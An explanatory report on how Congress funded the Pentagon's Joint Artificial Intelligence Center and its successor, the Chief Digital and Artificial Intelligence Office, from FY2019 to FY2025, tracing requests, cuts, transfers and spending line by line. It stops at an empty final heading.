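# Congressional funding of the Pentagon's AI offices, the JAIC and the CDAO, FY2019 to FY2026

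## How Congress funds a Pentagon office, and how to read the numbers

Since 2018, the US Department of Defense has tried to spread artificial intelligence across the armed forces through two offices, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which absorbed the JAIC in 2022. Congress funds such offices one fiscal year at a time. A fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year in which it ends, so FY2020 began in October 2019. The public record can contain five different figures for the same program in a single year, all correct, because each comes from a different stage of the funding process.

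### The two offices

Patrick Shanahan, then deputy secretary of defense, created the JAIC with a memo of 27 June 2018. According to Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018), the memo placed the center under the department's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, and made it responsible for establishing common standards, tools, shared data and expertise for the whole department. Deasy told a House subcommittee that the first projects would include forecasting helicopter repairs and speeding up search and rescue after disasters (*Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure Investments and Applications*, 2018). He added that the center would coordinate all the department's AI projects above $15 million but would not control funding for the services' and agencies' own projects. The JAIC's budget was therefore only part of the Pentagon's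 spending on AI.

In February 2022 the deputy secretary merged the JAIC with three other bodies to form the CDAO. *Statement for the Record* (Martell, 2024) lists them as the department's Chief Data Officer, the Defense Digital Service (a small team of software specialists) and the office behind Advana, a data and analytics platform. Craig Martell, who headed the CDAO when he testified, described the merger as one of "authorities and resources". According to the CDAO's own history, Advana came from the comptroller, the department's chief financial officer, and the CDAO moved under the research and engineering chief in 2025. A CDAO budget therefore covers a wider organization than a JAIC budget, so a rise from one to the other does not necessarily mean that the Pentagon was buying more AI.

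### Three accounts

Congress votes money by account, and an office draws on several accounts. The research account (research, development, test and evaluation, or RDT&E) pays for building and testing systems. The operating account (operation and maintenance, or O&M) pays for civilian staff, services and running costs. The procurement account buys finished equipment. Each account's money also lasts for a different period. The account headings in the Department of Defense's *Base for Reprogramming Actions* (2020) show that the Pentagon could commit FY2020 operating money only in that year, research money through FY2021 and procurement money through FY2022.

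Congress divides research and procurement money much more finely than operating money. The explanatory statement for the *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2020* (2019) defines the basic unit of budget control for research and procurement as the most specific item in the R-1 and the P-1, the Pentagon's lists of research and procurement lines. For operating money, the unit is the entire account. The Pentagon also submits an O-1, which splits the operating request into groups and subgroups, but one subgroup can hold a whole agency.

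This is why nobody can simply look up what the JAIC or the CDAO cost. Research lines are named after the office or a program. The office's civilian salaries, service contracts and running costs are included in much larger operating sums without being listed separately. Procurement lines have broad names. In FY2020, for example, the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Pentagon's central staff, had a single line called "Major Equipment, OSD", for which Congress appropriated $43.705 million.

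A search by office name also misses AI work funded through other organizations' budget lines. For example, Deasy listed the work of Project Maven, which applied AI to surveillance imagery, among the JAIC's early initiatives. But Congress appropriated Maven's FY2020 research money, $221.235 million, on a separate line under the Office of the Secretary of Defense, "Algorithmic Warfare Cross Functional Teams".

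### One line, from request to law

Every line in the research account has a number, called a program element. The JAIC's was 0604532K. The ending shows which organization holds the line. K is the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the department's networks, and D8Z is the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The JAIC answered to the chief information officer, but its research line was listed with the Defense Information Systems Agency's.

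The process starts with the President's budget request. The Pentagon justifies each program element in an Exhibit R-2, which lists costs by year and describes the work. The Defense Information Systems Agency's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) for the JAIC showed zero for both FY2018 and FY2019, although the center was by then operating on money that the Pentagon had asked Congress to reprogram in 2018. A zero in an R-2 table means only that the program element held no money.

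Two pairs of committees then examine the request. The armed services committees write the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), whose funding tables recommend an amount for each program. These tables are as detailed as the appropriations but provide no money. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2020 National Defense Authorization Act* calls the NDAA "a fairly reliable indicator of congressional sentiment" on particular programs, and readers can infer little more than that from an authorized figure.

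The appropriations committees decide on the money itself. Each chamber's committee writes a bill and a report explaining it. The House Appropriations Committee (2019) drafted its FY2020 report in May 2019, when the request for the activities covered by the bill was $698.2 billion. The reports still matter after the House and Senate agree on a common text. The FY2020 negotiators gave the language of both reports the same weight as their own statement, except where the bill or the statement specifically contradicted it. An instruction to an AI office may therefore appear only in one chamber's report.

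The FY2020 appropriations acts became law on 20 December 2019, 80 days into the fiscal year. Late passage is normal. *Defense Budget* (2026), from GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the department had worked under a continuing resolution in all but 4 of the last 49 fiscal years. A continuing resolution keeps the government running largely on the previous year's terms until a regular appropriation passes. No regular appropriation passed for FY2025.

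The annual appropriations act provides one sum for the whole defense-wide research account, which was $25.938 billion in regular funds for FY2020. The amounts for individual budget lines are in the explanatory statement, whose tables list the request beside the final figure and briefly explain any difference. Section 4 of the act gives this statement the same effect on the allocation of funds as a statement by a House-Senate conference committee. For FY2026, the tables in the statement for the *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026* have an extra column, headed "Mandatory", for money that Congress had already provided through reconciliation, outside the annual act.

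### The DD 1414: a worked entry

After enactment, the comptroller compiles the DD 1414, or Base for Reprogramming Actions. It is the most convenient single record of what Congress did to a budget line because it shows the request, every change and the result. It also sets the baseline for later movements of money. Congress gave the Pentagon 60 days to submit the FY2020 edition and barred reprogramming until it did.

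One entry in that edition is program element 0305245D8Z, "Intelligence Capabilities and Innovation Investments". It belonged to neither AI office, but it is a simple case, with one request and one cut. The document prints amounts in thousands of dollars; in millions the entry reads:

| Step | Amount, research account, FY2020 |
|---|---|
| Requested in the Pentagon's printed justification | $21.081 million |
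| Change by Congress: "Insufficient justification" | −$5.210 million |
| Base for reprogramming | $15.871 million |

Congress removed almost a quarter of the request. The two-word reason means that the committees found the case for the money inadequate, but they did not specify which part failed. Other stock phrases in the same document point to different problems. "Prior year carryover" means that a program still had money left from an earlier year, and "early to need" means that it requested money before it could use it. A cut for carryover implies much less doubt about the work than a cut for poor justification.

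Readers who look only at the totals can miss changes. Another line, "Combined Advanced Applications", began and ended at $58.667 million, but Congress had cut $15 million for "unjustified growth" and added $15 million as a "program increase". Congress allows the Pentagon to spend such increases only on the purposes given in the tables, so about a quarter of the program changed.

### Moving money after the act

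Congress lets the Pentagon shift some funds during the year as needs change. In *DOD Transfer and Reprogramming Authorities* (2020), Brendan McGarry of the Congressional Research Service distinguishes a transfer, which moves money between accounts, from a reprogramming, which moves it within one. The Pentagon calls both "reprogramming actions". Larger actions need prior approval from the chair and ranking minority member of each chamber's armed services and appropriations committees. So do actions that start a new program, end one for which Congress has appropriated money, or affect an item in which Congress has declared a special interest.

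Smaller movements within the research account need no prior approval. In FY2020 the limit was $10 million or 20 percent of the line, whichever was less, so the percentage applied to lines under $50 million and the dollar figure to larger ones. The limit is cumulative, so the Pentagon cannot avoid it by dividing a large movement into several small ones. For the entry above, 20 percent of $15.871 million is about $3.17 million, well below the $5.210 million that Congress had removed.

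Under a footnote to the entry, the Pentagon may not use these below-threshold movements to restore a specific congressional reduction, so it would have had to go to the committees to get any of the money back. It also needs prior approval to take money out of a program where Congress has added some.

The dollar limit for research rose to $15 million in FY2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). It was still $15 million in FY2026, and the 20 percent test had not changed. Small movements of money are hard for outsiders to follow because the Pentagon publishes its larger reprogramming actions one by one but reports the small ones to Congress afterwards, in summary spreadsheets.

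### What binds the Pentagon

The budget request is a proposal, and the NDAA's funding tables are a recommendation. The account totals in the appropriations act are law, and under the Constitution no money leaves the Treasury without an appropriation. Section 2214 of title 10 of the US Code permits later transfers only for higher-priority items that arise from unforeseen military requirements, and forbids them for any item for which Congress has denied funds. The FY2020 appropriations act capped transfers at $4 billion from the regular budget and $2 billion from the funds for overseas operations.

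The line-by-line tables and the approval thresholds are harder to classify. The Pentagon's own financial regulation requires it to seek the committees' approval, but McGarry reports that the department does not consider this requirement legally binding. Congress may be unable to make it binding because, in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a provision that let one chamber veto an executive decision without passing a law.

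In 2019 the Pentagon moved $2.5 billion to barriers on the Mexican border without asking the committees first. Congress responded by lowering the thresholds for FY2020, from $20 million to $10 million for procurement and from $15 million to $10 million for operating money. In February 2020 the Pentagon moved another $3.8 billion in the same way. An administration willing to anger the committees can evidently ignore them, but most programs can't risk it, because the same committees decide on their money again the next year. For an office like the JAIC or the CDAO, a cut in the explanatory statement was therefore close to binding in practice, whatever its legal status.

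### Five figures for one year

The last figure appears about two years after the first. Each request opens with a column of "actuals" for the fiscal year two years before the one it covers, so the amount for FY2020 appears in the request for FY2022. That amount is not a final count of money paid out, because the Pentagon could still commit FY2020 research funds until the end of September 2021, after it had sent Congress the FY2022 request.

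| Stage | Where to find the figure | Date for FY2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | R-1 and Exhibit R-2 | March 2019 |
| Authorized | NDAA funding table | December 2019 |
| Appropriated | Explanatory statement and DD 1414 | December 2019 and January 2020 |
| Revised | Reprogramming documents | From early 2020 |
| Spent | "Actuals" column of the FY2022 request | 2021 |

A revision can be very small relative to the budget it changes. In its 2020 omnibus request, which combined many reprogramming actions in one document, the Department of Defense asked to raise the Army's operating-forces budget by $3.105 million, from $45.561 billion to $45.564 billion. The same increase would have raised a research line the size of the worked entry by almost 20 percent.

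Comparing figures from different budget stages produces false trends. The Pentagon requested $21.081 million for "Intelligence Capabilities and Innovation Investments", and Congress appropriated $15.871 million. If the Pentagon had requested the same amount the following year, comparing that request with the earlier appropriation would have shown a 33 percent rise, even though the request had not grown. Mixing accounts is just as misleading, because a sum that includes operating money covers staff whom a research line leaves out.

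From here on, every figure for the two offices therefore includes its stage and account, as in "$15.871 million appropriated, research account". "Spent" refers to the actuals column, with the limitation just described. A research figure covers only the named research lines, not the full cost of an office.

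## The JAIC, FY2019 to FY2022: reprogrammed money and the first appropriations

Patrick Shanahan's memo came almost nine months into FY2018, after the Pentagon had sent Congress its FY2019 budget request. The JAIC therefore began work with reprogrammed money and received its first regular appropriation in FY2020.

### Starting on reprogrammed money

The Pentagon's *June 2018 Prior Approval Request (Omnibus)*, numbered FY 18-17 PA, asked the committees for $75 million for the new center. Of this, $70.0 million was research money for a new program (program element 0604532D8Z), and $5.0 million was operating money for the first staff. The JAIC's share was about 2.5 percent of the $2.957 billion that the Pentagon wanted to move in that part of the request. More than a third of that total came from Army military pay, partly because the Army was paying fewer enlistment bonuses than it had budgeted.

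The Pentagon planned to field working systems in at least two areas in the first half of FY2019, using the methods of Project Maven. For FY2018, it planned to improve predictive maintenance, which forecasts when equipment will fail, and to demonstrate strategic reasoning in wargames. It estimated that the whole effort would cost $1,745.6 million through FY2023, most of it from FY2020 onward. In July 2018, *DOD wants $75 million to establish Joint AI Center* (Doubleday, 2018) reported the estimate as $1.7 billion over six years.

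FedScoop's *White House looks to fund DOD's Joint AI Center*, published the following spring, put the JAIC's total funding since June 2018 at less than $90 million. The request does not show how much of the $75 million the committees approved, but if they approved all of it, the center had received less than $15 million more by then. The 2018 forecast called for another $89.1 million in FY2019, which the Pentagon said it would seek through further reprogramming.

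The FY2018 money could cover part of the gap because the Pentagon had until the end of FY2019, in September 2019, to commit the research funds. The $5.0 million in operating money expired a year earlier, about three months after the request. According to FedScoop, military personnel on loan staffed the center, so some of its labor costs probably stayed out of its budget.

### The FY2020 request

The Pentagon requested $208.834 million for the JAIC in FY2020, under program element 0604532K in the research account. The Defense Information Systems Agency's budget exhibit attributed the entire increase to the "functional transfer" of the JAIC from the chief information officer to the agency. The transfer explains why the line appeared in the agency's budget, but not its size, because the center had never had a regular budget to transfer.

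The request was about half of what the Pentagon had forecast nine months earlier, and the plans for later years had shrunk much further:

| Fiscal year | Forecast of June 2018 | Plan of March 2019, research account |
|---|---|---|
| FY2018 | $70.0 million | none |
| FY2019 | $89.1 million | none |
| FY2020 | $414.1 million | $208.834 million |
| FY2021 | $414.1 million | $34.134 million |
| FY2022 | $414.1 million | $34.134 million |
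| FY2023 | $344.2 million | $34.134 million |

The new plan totaled about $311 million for FY2020 to FY2023, a fifth of the $1,586.5 million in the old one. In it, the Pentagon proposed one large year followed by a small program, but its chief information officer, Deasy, described the first year as a small start and the second as the year of transformation and growth.

The later figures were probably placeholders. The Pentagon's plan for Project Maven similarly fell from $221.235 million in FY2020 to about $45 million a year afterwards, and the Pentagon's FY2021 requests for both programs were far higher than planned. But the committees had only the March 2019 plan when they considered the FY2020 request.

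The exhibit is also vague about how the money would be spent. The JAIC divided its work into national mission initiatives, which addressed problems common to several services, and component mission initiatives, which served one organization. It was already testing national initiatives in predictive maintenance and disaster relief. For FY2020 the exhibit describes one new initiative in detail, "cyber sense-making", which would detect intruders and compromised accounts on the Pentagon's networks. But its cost table puts the whole $208.834 million under "Product Development" without dividing it among the initiatives. The contractor and location were still to be determined, and the contract award was expected in March 2020. The exhibit lists five performance measures, including time and money saved, but sets no numerical target for any.

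### What Congress cut

House appropriators made the first cut to the JAIC request, removing $42 million and leaving about $166 million, according to Government Executive's May 2019 article *House Appropriators Take Aim at Some of the Pentagon's Most Ambitious Tech*. They were harsher on some other technology programs. They reduced a $92 million prototyping request from the Defense Innovation Unit, which works with commercial technology companies, to $17 million. They also blocked spending on moving data to JEDI, a planned $10 billion commercial cloud, until the Pentagon reported on changes to the program.

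The final cut to the JAIC was $25 million. FedScoop's *Final version of NDAA provides air cover for JEDI, MilCloud 2.0* quoted the reason as "insufficient justification" and attributed the cut to the final version of the FY2020 NDAA, probably by mistake. The passages it quotes about JEDI and milCloud 2.0, a second Pentagon cloud, also appear in the Congressional Record's *Explanatory Statement Submitted by Mrs. Lowey*, which accompanied the appropriations act. Congress finished both bills in December 2019, so they were easy to confuse. The article is therefore good evidence of the appropriation, but not of what the NDAA authorized.

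The Department of Defense's DD 1414 for FY2020 establishes that the JAIC's appropriation was $183.834 million, all in the research account. Congress cut the request of $208.834 million by $25.000 million, or 12 percent, for "insufficient justification."

Congress gave the same two-word reason for cuts to three other Defense Information Systems Agency lines, covering radio spectrum management, network security and satellite communications, and each of those cuts was 10 percent of the request. Some of the JAIC's $25 million cut may therefore have been routine trimming. But the House had begun with a much larger cut, and the JAIC bore more than half of the net reduction to the agency's research budget, so it was not all routine. The appropriators were not hostile to military AI in general, since they added $10 million that year for an AI-enabled sensor network on another line.

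The committees did not explain what was missing from the justification, but the exhibit has several possible gaps. It lists one undivided sum, no named contractor, and an award date more than five months into the fiscal year. To justify the growth, the Pentagon argued in the exhibit that the United States had to adopt AI faster than its adversaries, and that lessons from the first projects would spread across the department. FedScoop noted that a RAND Corporation study, required by an earlier NDAA, had also called for more resources and stronger organizational backing. These are reasons to spend more on military AI, but they do not show that a center less than two years old could use $208.834 million well in its first year with a regular budget, which is what appropriators had to decide.

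### Project Maven's larger line

Project Maven received the full $221.235 million the Pentagon requested for it in the FY2020 research account. Maven's request was only 6 percent larger than the JAIC's, but its funding ended up 20 percent larger because the JAIC's was cut. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's exhibit, the Pentagon also requested $20.825 million in operating money and $8.206 million in procurement money for Maven, for a total request of about $250 million.

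Vague paperwork cannot fully explain why Congress treated Maven and the JAIC differently. Maven's exhibit lists the same five headings for measuring performance, also without targets, and presents the research money as a single sum. But Maven had a more definite task, which was to detect and track objects such as people and vehicles in drone video so that analysts had less footage to screen. It was also an existing effort that the Pentagon had moved from another budget line, "Intelligence Capabilities and Innovation Investments", while most of the JAIC's proposed work had yet to begin.

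The Pentagon requested $250 million for Maven for FY2021. The House version of the NDAA would have cut $50 million of that, but Defense Daily reported that House and Senate negotiators supported the full amount. At that point the Pentagon planned $252 million for Maven in FY2022 and about $120 million a year from FY2023 to FY2025. Defense Daily linked the decline to the military services taking over the technology.

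### FY2021: a larger total, a smaller research line

In February 2020 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's director, presented the FY2021 request as an increase. Inside Defense reported that the request was for $290 million in research and operating money combined, compared with $242 million appropriated for FY2020.

The $242 million is much more than the $183.834 million in the DD 1414 because that document's JAIC line contains only research money. If the director's total covers the same two accounts in both years, subtraction gives the operating money:

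| Account | Appropriated, FY2020 | Requested, FY2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Research (named line) | $183.834 million | $132.058 million |
| Operating (implied) | about $58 million | about $158 million |
| Total given by the director | $242 million | $290 million |

The total rose by 20 percent. All of the growth was in operating money, which nearly tripled, while the research request was 28 percent below the previous year's appropriation and 37 percent below the previous year's request. The director's statement does not show the drop in research money, which on its own would suggest that the Pentagon was winding the JAIC down.

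Staffing is part of the explanation. Civilian salaries come from the operating account, and Federal News Network's *Trump budget projects doubling federal AI research spending by FY 2022* reported that the Pentagon expected to double the JAIC's workforce in FY2021. The Pentagon may also have reclassified some contract work from development to services. Either way, cuts and additions to the JAIC's budget became harder to see.

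This time Congress added to the research request. The Department of Defense's *FY 2021 DD 1414 Base for Reprogramming Actions* shows a request of $132.058 million and an addition of $5.000 million for "commercial geospatial analytics," for a total of $137.058 million. Even with the addition, the line was a quarter smaller than in FY2020.

The Pentagon did not ask for more during the year either, at least not in its main request to move funds. The Department of Defense's *Omnibus 2021* (2021), which sought to move about $3.3 billion of regular FY2021 funds, includes nothing for the JAIC among its defense-wide increases. Those increases do include $4.9 million in operating money to extend the Advana data platform to six combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations.

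### The turn toward warfighting

The JAIC's first initiatives were mostly in support functions. Its FY2020 exhibit lists maintenance, supply, personnel recovery and disaster monitoring alongside cyber defense. According to Inside Defense, the FY2021 request was meant to pay for the center's first AI applications for warfighting operations.

The clearest sign of the new priority was a five-year, $800 million task order that the JAIC gave the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton for AI products to support warfighting. Defense One's *The Pentagon's $800M Effort to Embed AI In Decisions in 'All Tiers'* reported the award in May 2020. The announcement, published by HSToday, tied the work to a new Joint Warfighting mission initiative.

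The $800 million would average $160 million a year over five years, more than the JAIC's whole research appropriation for FY2021. The task order itself provides no money, so the JAIC could use its full value only if Congress kept appropriating enough, or if money came from other accounts or organizations. The center therefore hoped to do more than its research line could support.

The JAIC was also building shared tools, including the Joint Common Foundation, a development environment meant to save each part of the department from building its own. MeriTalk's *DISA Awards $106M Contract for JAIC Work* describes a four-year task order for it. In January 2021, *The Next Steps For the Pentagon's AI Hub* (Bassler and Durkee, 2021) described "JAIC 2.0" as a shift from making products to providing AI services and support. Its first recommendation was to automate office work such as personnel, finance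 and contracts.

The funding fits the JAIC's shift to services better than its turn toward warfighting. A center that advises others and runs common tools needs staff and service contracts, and the FY2021 request grew in those areas. The DD 1414 entry has two lines, the request and the congressional addition. Neither separates warfighting from other work, so the appropriation cannot show how far the center's priorities had changed.

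### Department-wide totals

The JAIC accounted for a minority of the Pentagon's AI budget in these years. FedScoop put the FY2020 request for military AI and machine learning at $927 million. The JAIC's research request was about 23 percent of that and Maven's about 24 percent, so more than half of the request was outside these two lines. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for long-term research, had started its own $2 billion AI campaign in 2018.

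The following year's total is not comparable. Federal News Network reported that the Pentagon's AI budget would rise from $780 million in FY2020 to $841 million in FY2021, including $459 million for DARPA. But DARPA's $459 million, the JAIC's $290 million and Maven's $250 million add up to $999 million, so the $841 million must exclude at least part of one of them. The $780 million may also be defined differently from the $927 million requested for FY2020, so the difference is not evidence that Congress cut military AI funding by 16 percent.

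### FY2022 and the handover

The Pentagon's early plans are not a reliable guide to the JAIC's FY2022 funding. In 2018 the Pentagon forecast $414.1 million for that year, and in 2019 it planned $34.134 million, a twelvefold difference. For FY2021, one plan's figure was far above the actual request and the other's was far below it. The FY2022 R-1 and DD 1414 give that year's request and appropriation.

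The JAIC and its successor, the CDAO, both spent the money. The JAIC ran alone for the first four months of FY2022, from October 2021 until the merger that created the CDAO in February 2022. The CDAO then took over the JAIC's work and its uncommitted funds. These could include some of the $137.058 million in FY2021 research funds, which the Pentagon had until the end of September 2022 to commit. FY2022 research funds had the same two-year terms and remained available until September 2023. The "actuals" for the JAIC's last budgets can therefore include contracts that the CDAO signed.

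## The CDAO, FY2023 to FY2025: merged budget lines and a full-year continuing resolution

The CDAO first had research lines under its own name in FY2023. They belonged to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, not the Defense Information Systems Agency. The Pentagon requested three lines for the new office. In FY2024 Congress split the largest, bringing the total to five.

### What the five lines buy

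| Line | Program element | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Main line | 0604123D8Z | Advana, data quality, AI testing, talent programs, digital services |
| JADC2 | 0604122D8Z | Software and experiments for joint command and control |
| Alpha-1 | 0604133D8Z | Shared tools and services for building and testing AI |
| Intelligence line | 0604124D8Z | CDAO work within the Military Intelligence Program |
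| Management line | 0606135D8Z | Tools and guidance for responsible AI |

The main budget line covers work from several of the merged offices. HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO)*, a page in a commercial budget database, lists the Advana platform and the Defense Digital Service's prototyping, security testing and crisis response. It also lists SUNet, a secure platform on which the department develops AI with outside partners. The data-quality project includes managing logistics and personnel data and building automatic checks into Advana. Other projects cover testing frameworks for AI, training plans for digital staff, and courses on data and AI for senior leaders.

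JADC2 is the effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the services. HigherGov's *JADC2 Development and Experimentation Activities* describes a "data integration layer", software that takes in data from separate systems, converts it and sends it where commanders need it. The budget line also funds the applications that commanders use on top of that layer and the Global Information Dominance Experiment (GIDE), a series of events that test how well the connections work.

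The management line is small and has a misleading name. According to HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities*, it pays for technical products such as the Responsible AI Toolkit, an online portal for AI assurance, and templates for documenting datasets and models.

The figures below leave out the NDAA's authorizations and run from request to appropriation and then to spending, all in the research account.

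### FY2023: three lines

| Line, FY2023 | Requested | Change by Congress | Appropriated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main line | $273.340 million | +$5.000 million | $278.340 million |
| Intelligence line | $33.950 million | +$36.840 million | $70.790 million |
| Management line | $13.132 million | none | $13.132 million |
| Total | $320.422 million | +$41.840 million | $362.262 million |

The Department of Defense's *FY 2023 DD 1414 Base for Reprogramming Actions* lists three larger changes behind the small net change to the main line. Congress cut $25 million as "excess to need", meaning that the program had requested more than it could use. It added $20 million for pilot projects to integrate data on munitions and fuel, and $10 million for tactical AI at the combatant commands, for a net increase of $5 million.

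The intelligence line more than doubled because of a "classified adjustment". The public entry does not show what the extra $36.840 million was for.

The main line's appropriation was about twice the JAIC's research appropriation for FY2021, but it funded a broader organization. In FY2023, the CDAO spent $274.853 million under the main line and $12.394 million under the management line.

### FY2024: separating transfers from growth

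For FY2024 the Pentagon requested $615.246 million for the main line, 125 percent more than the year before. The Department of Defense's *FY 2024 DD 1414 Base for Reprogramming Actions* gives a final figure of $351.679 million. That is 43 percent less than the request, mostly because Congress moved $262.950 million to a new CDAO line for JADC2 and $44.919 million to another for Alpha-1.

| Line, FY2024 ($ million) | Requested | Transfers | Cuts and additions | Appropriated | Spent |
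|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main line | 615.246 | −295.567 | +32.000 | 351.679 | 340.858 |
| JADC2 | none | +287.010 | +56.000 | 343.010 | 359.077 |
| Alpha-1 | none | +44.919 | +10.000 | 54.919 | 52.909 |
| Intelligence line | 34.350 | none | none | 34.350 | 45.332 |
| Management line | 17.247 | none | −3.800 | 13.447 | 12.955 |
| Total | 666.843 | +36.362 | +94.200 | 797.405 | 811.131 |

Transfers between the CDAO's own lines cancel out in the bottom row. The remaining $36.362 million in transfers came from other Pentagon programs: $24.060 million for JADC2 and $12.302 million for SUNet, which moved from a special operations line. Congress also provided $94.2 million in net new money, 14 percent of the request.

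The real cuts to the main line totaled $32.9 million. Congress removed $19.5 million for a "big play pilot" because the requirement was undefined, and $13.4 million for GIDE because the Pentagon had overestimated its cost. These reasons are more specific than the one Congress gave the JAIC in FY2020, "insufficient justification". Congress also cut the management line by $3.8 million, 22 percent of the request, for "excess growth".

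Additions to the main line totaled $64.9 million, almost twice the cuts. The largest was $50 million for a "management innovation pilot". Smaller sums went to simulating autonomous systems, sending data securely over untrusted networks, and improving "SUNvana", whose name appears to combine SUNet and Advana. Congress also gave the JADC2 line $50 million for the Joint Fires Network, which shares targeting information, and a classified addition of $6 million. Alpha-1 received $10 million for an "autonomy enterprise platform".

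The CDAO's five lines totaled more than twice the FY2023 appropriation. Most of that growth was already in the Pentagon's request, and the money Congress moved to JADC2 and Alpha-1 equaled 89 percent of the increase in the request. It is less certain how fast those two programs grew, because the FY2023 main line may already have included some of the same work.

Splitting the line also tightened congressional control. Within a single line, the CDAO could have shifted money from Advana to JADC2 without asking the committees, unless Congress had reserved it for a particular purpose. After the split, such a shift was subject to the usual limits on reprogramming without approval. The Pentagon evidently accepted the division. Its FY2025 request already listed JADC2 and Alpha-1 separately when it was published on 11 March 2024, 12 days before the FY2024 appropriations act became law.

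### A misleading "enacted" figure

That timing explains an error on HigherGov, which lists $615.246 million as the amount "enacted" for the main line in FY2024. The page draws on the budget released in March 2024, before the FY2024 amount was enacted. An older HigherGov page correctly lists $615.246 million as the request.

The DD 1414 figures show that the main line rose 9 percent, from $351.679 million in FY2024 to $382.961 million in FY2025. The "enacted" figure makes it look as if the line shrank by 40 percent between FY2024 and the FY2025 request. The database also shows zero for JADC2 in FY2024, although Congress appropriated $343.010 million for it.

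### What the CDAO spent in FY2024

Spending on the five lines came to about $811 million, including $359 million for JADC2. Most of these figures come from the Department of Defense's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2025), which lists JADC2 under two budget activities. Almost all of JADC2's FY2024 money is under system development, while its FY2025 money is under management support, so either entry alone makes the program look as if it has just begun or ended.

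The R-1 lists "total obligational authority", the money available to a line after funds have been moved into or out of it. Alpha-1 and the management line both ended up 3.7 percent below their appropriations. Because the gap is the same for both, it is probably the deduction that federal agencies make for small-business research, and is not evidence that the CDAO was slow to use its money.

JADC2 finished $16.1 million above its appropriation, and the intelligence line finished $11.0 million above. Without approval, the Pentagon could add up to $15 million to JADC2 and up to 20 percent, or about $6.9 million, to the intelligence line. At least part of the extra money in each line must therefore have come from a larger reprogramming, a transfer or the separate emergency funding that Congress passed that year.

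### FY2025: a year without line-item appropriations

Two short continuing resolutions funded the Pentagon until 14 March 2025, generally at FY2024 levels. Congress then passed a third for the rest of the fiscal year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 Defense Appropriations* (2025), this law provided $141.2 billion for research across the department, $2.0 billion less than the request. It had no explanatory statement listing amounts for individual programs, so Congress set a total for the defense-wide research account but no amount for any CDAO line.

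Section 1422 of the law instead required the Pentagon to consult the defense appropriations subcommittees and submit a detailed spending plan within 45 days. The law also let the Pentagon start new programs, which a continuing resolution normally prevents, but only if the House or Senate version of the unpassed FY2025 bill had provided for them.

In the week after the law passed, the subcommittee chairs, Representative Ken Calvert and Senator Mitch McConnell, sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a letter with 181 pages of funding tables. Breaking Defense noted that these closely resembled the usual budget tables. Defense News' *Republicans offer defense spending tips after punting on a budget* (2025) presented them as the chairs' view of how the Pentagon should spend the money.

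According to the letter, the tables "indicate congressional intent". Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Fiscal Year 2025 Congressional Pentagon Budget Increases for the Full Year CR* questioned this, because Congress had voted before the tables became public and the chairs had reportedly not consulted Democratic appropriators. The tables were only advisory, but ignoring them could have cost the Pentagon money in FY2026.

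The Pentagon submitted its plan on 8 May 2025, nine days late, in the form of a DD 1414. The Department of Defense's *FY 2025 DD 1414 Base for Reprogramming Actions* gives these amounts for the CDAO:

| Line, FY2025 ($ million) | Requested | Transfers | Cuts and additions | Plan of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main line | 371.833 | +12.000 | −0.872 | 382.961 |
| JADC2 | 222.945 | +78.375 | none | 301.320 |
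| Alpha-1 | 53.307 | none | none | 53.307 |
| Management line | 9.262 | −12.000 | +12.000 | 9.262 |
| Total | 657.347 | +78.375 | +11.128 | 746.850 |

JADC2's apparent 35 percent increase came entirely from a transfer. The Pentagon moved the Joint Fires Network, worth $79.275 million, into the line from its Rapid Prototyping Program, and moved $0.9 million out to the Office of Strategic Capital, which supports private investment in defense technology. The request for the rest of JADC2 was at least 15 percent below the $262.950 million that Congress had separated from the main line the year before.

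The main line's extra $11.128 million also depended on a transfer. The plan includes a $12 million addition to the management line for a "secure document generation pilot program", and the Pentagon moved that money to the main line "for proper execution". Two other additions, of $3 million each, were for preparing data for large language models and for making data more accessible to AI users in the field. A cut of $6.872 million for "prior year underexecution", or slow use of earlier money, more than offset those two additions.

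The later R-1 repeats the plan's totals in a column headed "FY 2025 Enacted". Unusually, the "enacted" amounts for this year come from the Pentagon's own plan, which it wrote after consulting the subcommittees. The column shows nothing for the intelligence line. Actual FY2025 spending should appear in the FY2027 request.

### The $139.9 million figure

In February, Martin (2025) reported in *Breaking Down the DOD's Chief Digital & AI Office Budget for FY25* that the Pentagon was dedicating $139.9 million to the CDAO. Martin does not name an account, and the figure does not match any of the office's FY2025 research lines, either as requested or in the May plan.

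Its list of activities includes "AI/ML scaffolding" and DREAM, a program that designs reference models for AI systems. Both also appear in the description of the main line, so the $139.9 million may be a group of projects within the research budget. It could also be an operating figure, since the work involves staff and services. The account remains unidentified, but the sum cannot be the CDAO's whole budget, because the Pentagon requested $657.347 million for the office's research lines alone.

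### How the money compares with the priorities

The CDAO's main stated aims in these years were better data, Advana, joint command and control (JADC2), AI testing and a more skilled workforce. Only the funding for JADC2 is easy to follow. It received 43 percent of the office's research appropriations in FY2024 and 40 percent of the FY2025 plan.

Advana, data quality and talent shared the main line, and AI testing was spread across the main, Alpha-1 and management lines, so a rise in the main line could mean more money for any of them. In its additions, Congress favored pilots, autonomy, data for language models and tools for commands in the field, and never named workforce training. The Pentagon itself chose to reduce the management line, which paid for responsible AI tools, from a request of $17.247 million in FY2024 to $9.262 million in FY2025.

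The Pentagon said it requested $1.8 billion for AI across the department in FY2024. The CDAO's research request equaled 37 percent of that amount, but the office's share of the Pentagon's AI work was probably smaller, because much of its budget paid for data systems and command software that others might not count as AI.

Some members of Congress doubted that the office was moving fast enough. At a House hearing with Martell, a committee member asked why directives on AI, network security and software integration seemed "to have made little progress" after a year.

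### What the JADC2 money achieved

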